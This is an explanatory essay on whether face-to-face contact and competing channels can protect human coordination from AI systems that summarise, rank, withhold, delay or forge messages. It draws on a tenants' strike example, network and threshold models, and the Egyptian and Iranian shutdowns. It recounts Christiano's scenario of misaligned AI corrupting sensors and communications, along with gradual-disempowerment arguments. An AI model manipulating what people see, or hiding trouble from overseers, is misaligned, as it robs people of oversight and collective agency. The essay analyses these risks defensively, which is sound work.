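# Offline contact and competing channels as limits on AI control over human coordination

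## What an AI between people could control, and the reply that other channels remain

In AI-mediated communication, an AI system helps produce or transform the messages people send each other. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, trace it from "smart replies", which offered a few short answers to an incoming message, to language models that write whole messages to fit a conversation. Mail and messaging services now also use AI to sort and summarise incoming messages. An *AI intermediary* is an AI system that can select, summarise, rewrite, delay, withhold or invent what passes between people.

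Whoever controls an AI that people communicate through could make it harder for them to act together. A common reply is that people have other channels. They can meet, telephone, consult another company's AI or look up a record. The strength of this reply depends on what those channels can carry and whether the same controller can interfere with them.

Suppose the landlord of a building with forty households announces a rent increase. The tenants have a group chat in an app whose AI summarises each tenant's unread messages. One tenant, Ana, proposes that everybody refuse to pay the increase from the first of the month. Refusing alone risks eviction, but refusing along with half the building is much safer, so each tenant's choice depends on what the others will do. *Coordination* is people acting together because each expects enough others to act too.

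Suppose twenty-five households would each refuse if at least twenty others did. If every pledge reaches everyone, each household counts twenty-four others, and they all refuse. If the summaries mention only twelve of the pledges, nobody refuses, even though no tenant has changed her mind about the rent or read a false sentence.

In the bad case, the tenants lacked something close to *common knowledge*, which a group has when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Ana would create it by reading her proposal aloud in the lobby with all forty households present. A *channel* is any route by which one person's message or a shared fact reaches another person. The lobby is a channel, and so are the chat, a phone call, a talk on the stairs and the lease in a drawer.

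### From reading to inventing

The powers of an AI intermediary can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. With the weaker powers, the tenants still have every original message and could check it. A message they receive from an AI with the strongest powers may not come from anyone in the building.

An AI that carries people's messages has to read them before it can use its other powers. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (January 2026), which announces an AI overhaul of a mail service with 3 billion users, describes a feature that identifies a user's most important contacts, partly by inferring relationships from the content of messages. The same kind of inference, run over the tenants' mail, would show who is organising. Companies do limit who can see such information. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) describes a design in which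 Meta's AI summarises a chat without Meta or WhatsApp seeing the messages or the summary. If the design works as described, it prevents the company from spying, but it doesn't limit the AI's other powers, such as leaving the date of a meeting out of a summary.

Such an AI could also rank messages. Gmail's AI Inbox, which Google first gave only to testers, puts messages it rates as high-stakes at the top, such as a bill due tomorrow or a dentist's reminder. BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*, written after a Google briefing, describes a list of suggested to-dos in order of urgency, followed by a digest of other topics grouped by theme. If the inbox places Ana's message below the parcel notices, a tenant can still find it by scrolling.

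Summarising goes further, because many people will read only the summary. Gmail places an AI summary at the top of long threads. Google launched this feature for free in the United States, in English first. In November 2026 Google (2026) began extending these summaries, along with a drafting tool, to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for organisations and schools. Both features are on by default, though users and administrators can turn them off. WhatsApp, by contrast, left its chat summaries off by default. Gmail also answers paying subscribers' questions about their inboxes, so a tenant could ask what the group had agreed and get an answer instead of the messages.

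WhatsApp also promises that nobody else in a chat can see that a member used a summary. This is reasonable for privacy, but it means Ana can't tell whether her neighbours read her words or a two-line digest, and the neighbours can't tell this about each other. Even a perfectly honest summariser therefore removes some of the common knowledge that a group chat would otherwise provide.

When an AI rewrites a message, the recipient sees only the finished text. Gmail's Help Me Write, for example, drafts messages from a prompt or polishes what the user has typed, and the sender can review the result before sending it. If the tool softens "I won't pay" into "I have some concerns about the increase", only the sender can notice the change.

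Huq and colleagues tested how suggestions of this sort affect groups. In 80 online sessions with 711 people in total, groups of three or four discussed a divisive political topic over four three-minute rounds, and participants could switch groups. Some participants received AI suggestions based on their own stance, while others received suggestions that also took into account the views of the rest of the group. Segregation by opinion, the tendency of like-minded people to end up in the same group, stayed much the same with the first kind of suggestion and fell significantly with the second. Many participants adopted few suggestions or none. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers simply told people to write in the same considerate way and found no detectable effect on the network.

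That was a welcome effect, and neither version of the tool drove people apart. Half an hour among paid strangers is also very different from life in a tenants' association. Still, how the model was prompted changed who kept talking with whom, even though many people ignored the suggestions. Whoever decides how to prompt the model in the tenants' app has some influence over which tenants stay in the conversation.

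When an AI withholds a message, the recipient doesn't know to look for it. Gmail's spam blocking, which Google names among its established uses of AI, is a form of withholding that nearly everyone welcomes. Delay can have much the same effect, since a notice that arrives the morning after the meeting is about as useful as one that never arrives.

The highest level of control is inventing messages, and products with the basic ability to do this are already on sale too. Gmail's Suggested Replies draft answers in the user's style for them to approve. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI launches a ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages* (2026), OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that can search a Mac user's message history, draft replies and answer contacts on the user's behalf. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profiles AI-Powered Messaging* describes an AI agent that answers customers'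 routine questions for a business, such as whether a table is free on Saturday. It hands over the questions it can't answer, and the owner can step in at any time. In each case, a person or firm has authorised the product to write in their name. Forging a message in which Ana calls off the refusal would require the same ability, but without her authorisation.

All six powers therefore already exist in shipped products, in versions meant to serve the user. How much people rely on them is less clear. BGR reports Google's figure that, among business customers who turn to Help Me Write in Gmail or Docs, 70% accept what it suggests. Google is reporting on its own product, and the figure covers only people who had already chosen to use the tool. It also doesn't measure how much of the text they send comes from those suggestions. The 3 billion figure counts people with Gmail, and is little evidence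 of how many read a summary and skip the thread.

### How the worry developed

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this worry before these products existed. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a world in which machine-learning systems run factories, finance and defence so well that people can judge them only by results. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want; a *misaligned* system pursues something else.) People add sensors, audits, and audits of the auditors, and they penalise every deception they discover. The systems learn to keep all trouble out of the reports. Eventually they corrupt the sensors and disrupt communications, and every report is good while people lose control. Christiano didn't offer this as his forecast. He assumed that alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse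 than he expected, and he guessed that the story sat around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

In the discussion underneath, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent commenter on AI risk, asked what would keep people in this world from going collectively insane as nations and political factions aimed AI-written propaganda at each other. Christiano answered that automated systems would usually have looked at a message before he did. They would tell him its intended effect, and he could respond accordingly or decide not to read it. He considered this a minor part of the protection and put more weight on legal liability, on deposits that senders would forfeit for harmful messages, and on reputation.

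Wei Dai considered how such a filter could handle an attacker who tells an AI assistant to befriend Christiano over a long period and win him over to some ideology through what looks like normal conversation. He guessed that the filter would model what the real, uncompromised sender might naturally say and flag anything at or beyond the edges of that model. But if someone had honestly changed his mind, his own AI would warn him that voicing the new view would raise his risk of being blocked, and he might keep quiet. The filters' models would then do more than people's own thinking to determine which ideas people share. A bad filter would also be hard to repair, because anyone who proposed a repair could look like another attacker.

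Christiano replied that his design would judge a message's likely effect, not the sender's state of mind, and argued that a defender as capable as the attacker could do this. He also conceded that the two designs would look much alike for the slow moral persuasion Wei Dai was describing. They were discussing moral and philosophical progress, but the same difficulty applies to tenants. A tenant who has paid on time for eleven years and suddenly calls for a refusal is acting out of character, and collective action often starts that way. A filter that favors expected messages would be most likely to block the message that matters most, even if nobody had designed it to work against tenants.

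In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society without an attacker or a sudden takeover. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces that work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which they write might make it harder for people to coordinate and so reduce their ability to resist. This matters because uprisings and coups require coordination, and Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of either among the checks on autocratic states. They also expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that curate, interpret and personalise it.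 They present the step from there to failed coordination only as a possibility, based on an argument about incentives that no measurements yet support.

The controller in these scenarios may be a misaligned AI, as in Christiano's story, a company that runs the app, or a state that can give orders to several companies at once. The difference matters for any defence. There is no publicly known case of a misaligned AI controlling a population's communication, but companies and states already have ways to control communication, and an AI intermediary would give them more precise ones.

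### The redundancy reply

A sceptic can grant everything above and still think the tenants will manage. *Redundancy* means having more than one channel able to do the same job, and the tenants seem to have plenty of it. Put as an argument, the reply has four premises:

1. Other channels exist.
2. They are independent of the AI intermediary.
3. People will use them.
4. They will last.

If all four hold, the controller's task is very hard. To keep the tenants from coordinating, it must simultaneously corrupt every route Ana's proposal could take and keep the different versions consistent. Only one neighbour needs to check on behalf of all forty households, by ringing Ana, learning that she sent a message that never arrived, and pinning up a note in the lobby. A company caught doing this would also lose the trust that made its app worth controlling, so the chance of exposure should deter it.

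The reply that other channels remain works best against the strongest forms of control, such as forging or withholding messages. Tenants can expose a forged message from Ana by asking her about it, and they discover a withheld one when she mentions it in person. The reply is weaker against ranking and summarising. Every summary leaves something out, so a tenant who discovers an omission learns little about whether anyone intended it.

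That other channels exist is plainly true for the tenants today. They live in the same building.

Independence is a stronger requirement than redundancy. *Independent channels* are channels that do not fail, and cannot be tampered with, through the same cause. In a *common-cause failure*, one event or one controller disables several channels that look separate. If the tenants move from the group chat to email and the same AI model summarises both, they still have the same intermediary. Whether channels are independent also depends on which controller is being considered. Two rival companies' apps may be independent of each other's owners but still be subject to the same government. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes people who have redundancy without independence. They have a hundred other cameras to expose tampering with any one link, but this fails to protect them because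 machines built the sensors and the communications infrastructure, and other machines maintain the systems meant to catch abuse.

The premise about use concerns people more than equipment. A *second-channel check* is confirming a message by a route that the first intermediary does not control, as when the neighbour rings Ana. People make such checks out of suspicion or habit. A well-made omission arouses no suspicion, so they may have to rely mostly on habit. One such habit is *multi-homing*, regularly using more than one competing service for the same purpose. Tenants who already keep a second group chat on another company's service will notice a discrepancy without looking for one.

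Whether the channels will last is the hardest of the four to judge now. A service has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This draws people to the services that others already use, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pull towards AI-mediated culture. The stairs will still be there in ten years, but by then Ana may have no neighbour's phone number outside the app, and no reason to have asked for one until she needs it.

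## How many independent routes people need to coordinate

The tenants' channels form a network, with people as the points and channels as the links. A *cut* is the smallest set of links whose removal leaves no route between two groups.

Suppose the forty households live on two staircases, twenty on each. Neighbours on the same staircase talk constantly, but only three pairs of tenants know each other across the staircases. Stopping news from crossing would require breaking all three links. By Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, the smallest number of links that must be broken to separate two groups equals the largest number of routes between them that share no links, which here is three.

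These routes are not independent if all three pairs talk only through the same app, or if Ana is one end of all three links. To judge independence, the tenants would have to find the smallest number of companies, authorities or people that could together close every route between them. That number can be one even in a network with thousands of links.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Let p be the chance that a controller has compromised any one channel, and suppose this chance doesn't depend on whether it has compromised the others. The chance that it has compromised all k channels is then p^k. With p = 0.3 and four channels, this is 0.8%.

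The channels may also share a cause of failure, such as a supplier that all four services rely on, which disables them all at once with probability q. Total failure then happens if this cause strikes, or if it doesn't and every channel fails independently, so its probability is q + (1 − q)p^k. With q = 0.1 and the same four channels, this is 10.7%, about thirteen times as high as without the shared cause.

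| Number of channels | All fail, independent channels | All fail, with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Adding channels cannot bring the risk below q. Going from four channels to ten reduces it only from 10.7% to 10.0%, whereas keeping four channels and halving q reduces it to 5.8%. A fifth app that runs on the same supplier as the other four therefore reduces the risk very little.

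The values of p and q here are invented, and the formula assumes that channels are compromised at random. A real controller would choose its targets, and would probably begin with the channels that most people use.

The formula also assumes that one surviving channel is enough. This is true when the controller is withholding a message, since a single honest copy defeats the attempt. Forgery is harder to counter, because a tenant who hears two versions must decide which to believe. Asking Ana herself is still the better check, but suppose the tenant instead believes whatever most of her three channels report. If each channel has a 30% chance of being compromised, and the compromised ones all carry the same forgery, it fools her whenever at least two are compromised. The chance of this is 21.6%, compared with a 2.7% chance that all three are compromised, as withholding would require.

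### How far word can spread offline

Suppose people can't use the apps, or don't trust them, and have only their offline links. Whether word can still cross a city depends mostly on c, the mean number of these links per person. Let S be the share of the population in the largest group whose members can all reach each other through chains of contacts.

If links fall at random in a large population, S follows from one observation. A person is outside the connected part only if none of her links leads into it. On average she has cS links into it, and with random links the chance of having none is e^(−cS). The share outside is therefore 1 − S = e^(−cS), which gives

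S = 1 − e^(−cS).

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, and word spreads only within small groups. Above 1, the connected share grows quickly, reaching 58% at c = 1.5, 80% at c = 2 and 94% at c = 3. At c = 3, most of the remaining 6% have no offline links.

Three links per person is harder to reach than it sounds, because a link counts only if people would use it for this purpose. Someone who has five offline contacts and a 30% chance of passing a risky message to each has an effective c of 1.5. A message from a random person then has a 58% chance of starting inside the connected part and reaching 58% of the population. Otherwise it reaches only a small group.

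Real friendships also spread news to fewer people than random links do because they are clustered, meaning that a person's friends tend to know each other. If Ana tells Ben and Carla, the link between Ben and Carla brings the news to nobody new. In the extreme case, the forty households form ten groups of four, and each household knows only the other three in its group. Each household has three links, as in the random network that connects 94% of people, but its news reaches only 10% of the building.

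Physicists and mathematicians study less extreme cases in percolation theory, which concerns how far something spreads when only some links work. *Random graphs with clustering* (2009) gives an exactly solvable model in which more clustered networks have a smaller connected part when nearly all links work. In some cases in *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties*, clustering shrinks the connected part by more than half. One conjecture was that strong enough clustering would enlarge it instead. *General and exact approach to percolation on random graphs* (2015) describes a network that met the condition for strong clustering but still had a smaller connected part, because many links led to people already reached.

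Clustering also slows the spread of news. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, compares two networks of thirty people, each of whom hears from three friends. After four steps, a person in the clustered network has received news from only about a third of the group, while a person in the network where friends of friends are mostly strangers has received it from almost everyone.

Speed matters because a controller may need only to delay people. If each informed person tells one new person a day, the number informed doubles daily, and news that starts with one person reaches a million in about 20 days, since 2^20 is just over a million. Starting with a public meeting of a thousand people would cut that to about ten days. Both figures are best cases, because as word spreads, more of the people it reaches have already heard it. Forty households would need six days at best. If the rent is due in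 five, an app can delay them long enough by holding back Ana's message, even though every neighbour will eventually hear of it on the stairs.

### Why a connected crowd may still not move

Once people have learned a fact, whether they act on it depends on how many others they see acting. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number of others she needs to see acting before she joins in. Her threshold may be high because she has a lot to lose or because she cares little about the cause.

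Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, though a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

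A controller could get nearly the same result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the person with threshold 1 joins, but the person with threshold 2 doesn't see it. She counts one rioter and stays out. The person with threshold 3 counts two and stays out, as does everyone after him, so the riot ends at two people. This happens even though everybody in the square can still reach everybody else, which makes the crowd almost impossible to divide by the measure of cuts.

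Evenly spread thresholds make the crowd unusually fragile, but Granovetter found sudden jumps with a more natural distribution too. He gave the 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with a mean of 25, then varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds differ. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbed slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 just past that point.

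The basic model assumes that everyone sees and responds to everyone else. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends count for more than strangers. A man who joins once half the crowd is rioting would normally stay out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if he has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and each friend counts double, he responds as if 63 of 120 people were rioting, or 52.5%, and he joins. Friends he can see in person could therefore partly make up for a count that an AI had lowered. But friendship can also block a riot. When Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter.

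Chance alone can also stop a crowd. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a large city where thresholds are evenly spread, 51% of them would end with one rioter or none. This makes hidden control hard to prove. If the tenants' refusal fails, they can't tell from the outcome whether a summary left out an early pledge, whether the building happened to have no one willing to go second, or whether most people didn't mind the increase.

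In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them occasionally join a little too early or hold back a little too long, with an average error rate of 3%. With the bell curve at its critical point and no errors, nearly everyone joined in only a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100. With the small errors, everyone had joined in all of the crowds within about 25 rounds, because somebody eventually joined early and bridged the gap in thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

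Hiding one early mover therefore works much better against a small group than against a city, where others will soon move by accident. To hold back a large population, a controller would have to keep hiding new movers, which an AI that handles every message could do. The errors in Macy and Evtushenko's model are random and go in both directions, so their result doesn't cover a summariser that consistently undercounts.

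### Why many private messages may fail

In threshold models, people respond to actions they have already seen. But people often must commit before seeing anyone else act, and then they need to know what the others know. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed how far private messages can fall short of providing that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the argument with two people, Lizzi and Joanna, and the argument is easy to apply to a rent dispute.

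Suppose there is a 51% chance that the increase is lawful, in which case both women should pay, and a 49% chance that it is unlawful. If it is unlawful, both gain by refusing together, but a woman who refuses alone loses more than she would gain if both refused. Only Lizzi finds out which it is. If it is unlawful, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which sends back a confirmation. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and each woman can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

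If Joanna receives nothing, either the increase is lawful, which had a 51% chance, or it is unlawful and the message got lost, which had a 0.49% chance. So she is 99% sure that the increase is lawful, and she pays.

Suppose instead that Lizzi's computer has sent its message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which has a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a 0.99% chance. It is slightly more likely that Joanna heard nothing, in which case she will pay. If Lizzi refuses, she will more likely than not be refusing alone. So Lizzi pays, even though she knows the increase is unlawful.

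Suppose that Joanna received the message, sent her confirmation and heard nothing more. Her confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than Lizzi's answer to it, and if it did, Lizzi is in the position just described and will pay. So Joanna pays too. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Both women still pay with a 1% loss rate, when about a hundred messages pass on average before one gets lost.

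Extra channels don't solve this problem. Sending each message by four routes makes losses much rarer, but the argument applies to any chance of loss above zero. Meeting in smaller groups may not solve it either. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds in a variation of the game where more than two players meet publicly but never all together. By this reasoning, a meeting on each staircase would not achieve what one meeting in the lobby would.

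Hardly anyone reasons this way, and the game leaves out how people judge what others know. Chwe discusses several ways to relax its assumptions. People might need only to be 90% sure that others are 90% sure, and so on. More plausibly, they recognise from experience the situations that produce common knowledge, such as making eye contact, without working through the layers. Two real neighbours would probably refuse after a couple of confirmations. The game is more useful for showing that knowing a fact differs from knowing that others know it than for predicting what tenants would do.

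### What a public gathering adds

Chwe uses this difference to explain why people hold ceremonies and rallies. A public event gives everyone present a message and also shows them that the others have received it. Email can do the same on a smaller scale. If Ana sends her proposal to forty households with all the addresses visible, each recipient knows who else received it, but if she uses blind copy, they all get the same message without knowing about the others.

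Authorities can exploit the difference. In 1977 the Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the long-fixed price of bread, and major riots followed. Later the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe observes that people could notice their own loaves had changed, but they couldn't be sure how many others had noticed. AI summaries that the tenants read separately have a similar effect.

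The number of links is again a poor guide to whether people can coordinate. Chwe describes two networks, a square and a kite, that each connect four people with four links. Each person is willing to act if at least three of them act in total, and tells her neighbours how willing she is. In the square, each person has two neighbours and knows that three people are willing, including herself. But she doesn't know what her neighbour has heard from the person on the far side, so she can't count on that neighbour, and nobody acts. In the kite, three of the people form a triangle and the fourth is linked to one of them. The three in the triangle know one another's willingness and know that the others know it, so they act.

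Clustering helps people coordinate, even though it wastes links when the aim is to spread news. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, divides people into stages, from initial adopters to late ones. A network helps them coordinate by letting each stage learn about the earlier ones and by creating common knowledge within each stage. Some networks can therefore work better than others with far more links. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) similarly finds that local clustering is a strong signal of who can succeed at tasks that require common knowledge. A population with only tight circles of friends may have many groups that are ready to act but have few ways to hear of one another. People with only scattered acquaintances may hear all the news but still wait to act.

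Chwe also retells an episode from Richard Wright's autobiographical novel *Black Boy* in which one conversation is enough to defeat a plan to turn two men against each other. A white foreman tells Wright that a Black co-worker, Harrison, is waiting for him with a knife, and tells Harrison that Wright means to kill him. He urges Wright to let the white men do the talking. Wright finds Harrison alone in the basement, and they discover that neither is angry, though Harrison already has an open knife in his pocket. Until they talked, the foreman had controlled what each man heard about the other.

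Common knowledge doesn't help with every kind of collective action. Chwe applies it to situations where each person wants to take part if enough others do. Seeing all her neighbours pledge in the lobby won't persuade a tenant who would rather let them take the risk and still get the lower rent. A public meeting also lets the landlord see who came.

All these models assume that a channel either delivers a message or fails, so they leave out how an AI intermediary can affect coordination while delivering every message. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two workers who can communicate only through their firm's AI assistant, which forwards their reports unchanged. The firm decides how much the assistant tells them about the project beforehand, which affects how honest they are with each other. For example, a worker who learns that conditions are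 good may exaggerate how strongly he wants to act, to persuade his colleague to act too.

In this model, the policy that is best for the firm can leave both workers worse off than if they talked directly without any project information. If they can reject the assistant and talk directly, the firm has to offer a policy they would accept. A direct channel can therefore protect people even when they never use it. This protection depends on the workers knowing which policy the firm has chosen. That is an assumption of the model, and it may not hold for the tenants, who see only the summaries.

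## Talking face to face

The tenants' most direct channel is talking in the same room. It needs no account or supplier, so by default nothing can summarise, delay or withhold what Ana tells her neighbours in the lobby. A controller who wanted to interfere would have to get a person or a device into the room.

Ana's neighbours also know who is speaking, because they recognise her face, voice and way of arguing from years of meeting her on the stairs. They don't need a phone to confirm it. This protects only people who already know each other. A stranger who claims to speak for tenants in the landlord's other buildings is about as hard to check as an unknown number, and he could be working for the landlord.

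People in a room also watch each other listen. If Ana names the first of the month and Ben nods, she sees the nod, Ben sees that she has seen it, and thirty-eight other tenants see them both. This creates common knowledge in about a second. If a dozen people stare at the floor instead, everyone learns before risking eviction that support is weaker than the chat suggested.

### How much talking helps people cooperate

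In a *social dilemma*, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person case. Players who cared only about their own winnings would ignore anything the others said beforehand, because there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published experiments and found that communication was the strongest and most reliable predictor of cooperation. Pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did.

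A later meta-analysis combined forty-five results and compared ways of communicating. It measured the effect as d, the difference in average cooperation between people who could and couldn't communicate, divided by the standard deviation. The effect was 1.01 for communication of all kinds, 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who had talked face to face would be more cooperative than 89% of the people who couldn't communicate, and the average person who had used written messages would be more cooperative than 68% of them.

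The effect was also larger in larger groups, which is encouraging for a building of forty households. Writing still helps, so a tenants' chat is worth having even if nobody meets. But part of the gap between speech and writing comes from other differences between the experiments. Players in a laboratory also have much less to lose than tenants facing eviction.

Researchers disagree about why talking face to face increases cooperation. Some point to promises, which people make easily in person and then dislike breaking. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested this against two other explanations: that talking makes people feel closer, and that it lets them judge whether the other person is likely to cooperate. In the experiment, face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The paper attributed about 41 of those points (74%)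 to people judging each other and acting on what they had learned. The published version also treats commitment to promises as an important factor.

If judging people matters that much, an AI drafting tool could weaken a written channel even when it changes no facts. For example, it might turn a hesitant tenant's pledge and a determined tenant's pledge into the same confident sentence, so readers could no longer tell which tenant would keep their word. This is a guess based on the result from He et al., who didn't test AI-written messages.

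Talking can also persuade some people to cooperate when common knowledge alone doesn't. Social dilemmas reward free riding, but many people cooperate anyway after they have talked to each other.

### How Egyptians heard about the protests of 2011

People also used these channels in the Egyptian uprising of 2011, when the stakes were much higher. The protests began on 25 January, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. In *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (2012), Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson report a survey of about 1,000 people who had joined the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Of these, 48.4% first heard about the protests face to face and 28.3% through media used for personal contact, such as Facebook. Only 4% first heard from satellite television.

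The interviews took place about two weeks after Mubarak resigned. The researchers found people by asking each respondent to recommend others. This *snowball sampling* follows friendships, so it probably favours people with many friends among the protesters. Everyone in the sample had protested, so the survey can't show what kept other people at home. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Social media and participation in political protest*, the researchers warned that the sample might not represent the protesters as a whole. Three-quarters of respondents were men, and 52% had a Facebook profile.

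A later analysis of the same survey reverses the order of the two channels. Asked where they first heard about the protest of 25 January, 48% of people said Facebook and 31% said face-to-face conversation. The two analyses presumably cover different groups of respondents. People who joined on the first day used social media more than those who joined later, and Tufekci and Wilson found that social media use greatly raised the odds of attending on the first day, even after controlling for other factors. The first-day protesters may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed, but the organisers' own accounts suggest that Facebook did help.

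Protests in Egypt had rarely drawn more than 1,000 people before 25 January, when more than 30,000 probably took part. The organisers had spent years building a following online. A Facebook group named after Khaled Said, a young man killed by police, had hundreds of thousands of followers, mostly people new to politics. On the afternoon of 24 January, the organisers posted starting points in Cairo and six other cities, with slogans and phone numbers. The next day, one organiser reached his site and found perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 people who had come early, most of them strangers to him.

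Egyptian organisers relied on meetings for work that needed trust. The 6 April Youth, one of the main groups, assumed that its online following included informers, so it held weekly meetings around the country to find people it could depend on. About thirty organisers planned the protest at secret locations in Cairo. Many of these people had met through Facebook. One early member remembered walking around the group's first meeting asking everyone's name.

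### Egypt switches off its networks

Just after midnight on 28 January 2011, the government shut down almost every internet provider in Egypt, sparing one that served the stock exchange. Mobile phones stopped working in most of the country that morning. The protests grew anyway. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’*, gives estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 people in Tahrir Square on 25 January and more than 200,000 in central Cairo on 28 January.

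Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown spread the protests. Until then, the Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On 28 January they broke out in eight places across the city, by his count. By six that evening protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

His explanation builds on threshold models like Granovetter's, but in his version each person looks only at her own contacts. Suppose a woman will join once a third of her contacts are protesting. On an ordinary day she follows thirty people, six of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. When the networks are shut down, she sees only her nine neighbours, and once four of them join the protest, she does too. She would stay at home if too few of her neighbours were protesting, so a shutdown spreads protest only if active people already live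 in many neighbourhoods.

Gerbaudo supports this conclusion with two other explanations. Young middle-class Egyptians saw the internet as one of the few freedoms the government had given them, and losing it overnight angered people who had stayed neutral. One activist's cousin had mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook, then joined the protests when the government cut communications. The shutdown also stopped people from following events from home or checking on their families. A 24-year-old football supporter said friends of his went to the protests to look for brothers and sisters they couldn't phone, and so added to the crowd.

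This evidence comes from interviews with 15 middle-class activists whom Gerbaudo found by snowball sampling. It leaves out people who stayed at home because they couldn't reach their friends. He notes that the movement had already been on the streets for three days and that the Muslim Brotherhood, a large and long-established organisation, had come to support it. Before the shutdown, activists had also planned a major protest for Friday 28 January. Many Egyptians gather at mosques on Fridays and can find a crowd there without receiving a message.

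The protests might therefore have grown as much, or more, with the phones working. When Hassanpour first presented his argument, he also compared past revolutions, but the comparison mixed social media with mass media and was inconclusive. The events in Cairo fit his explanation but don't rule out the others. They still show that a large crowd can gather without phones or the internet once people know roughly where to go.

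Shutdowns like Egypt's are weaker evidence about an AI intermediary. Egyptians found on the same morning that their phones had stopped working, and each knew that everyone around them had found out too. If an AI leaves Ana's message out of forty summaries, nobody sees a sign that something is wrong, so nobody has a reason to get angry or go down to the lobby to find out what happened.

### Iran's blackout of January 2026

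Fifteen years later, Iran cut far more channels at once. Protests over prices began in Tehran's markets on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. At first the authorities mostly slowed or disrupted connections. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes phones that appeared connected while almost no data passed, so people could not easily tell whether they had been cut off.

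On the evening of 8 January, the Iranian authorities shut down international internet access, the domestic network, mobile phones, text messages and landlines. They had left the domestic network running in the shutdowns of 2019 and June 2025. Filterwatch traces the nationwide shutdown to a directive from the Supreme National Security Council. A household in Tehran with five apps, two mobile phones and a landline would still have lost every channel, because all of them depended on the same authority.

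Large protests continued without them at first. L'Orient Today (2026) calculated that protests peaked at 178 on 8 January, using a joint count by two American research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) gives the groups' later figures. They recorded 116 protests in their 9 January update, including twenty with more than 1,000 people, and footage from that night shows crowds in Tehran. The next four daily updates recorded 60, 22, 14 and 7 protests. The groups recorded none on 14 or 15 January, one on 16 January, and none from 17 to 28 January.

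These figures are too low, because the researchers relied on videos and witnesses that the blackout also cut off. People at the border with Iraqi Kurdistan told the BBC that demonstrations had continued into the week of 12 January, though the BBC found no hard evidence of this. But witnesses whose accounts got out described quiet streets, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported on 16 January that monitors said the protests had subsided after a crackdown that killed thousands.

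The killing makes it impossible to isolate the blackout's own effect. The Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, 5,858 of them protesters, and was investigating another 17,091. A resident near Tehran described checkpoints on every block where security forces searched cars and phones. Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based in London, said the blackout appeared closely timed to the crackdown. Governments also tend to cut communications when they expect the largest protests, so turnout may fall afterwards for other reasons.

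On 16 January Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, called on social media for coordinated protests that weekend. Internet connectivity in Iran was then about 2% of normal. The researchers recorded no street protests that weekend, but people may have stayed home because they never heard the call or because they feared being shot.

Offline organising continued for a few days during the blackout, but the blackout and the killings together ended the large street protests. Smaller kinds of contact continued. People chanted slogans from their windows, and groups of young men and women gathered briefly and ran when security forces arrived. One person travelled about 600 miles to upload a video.

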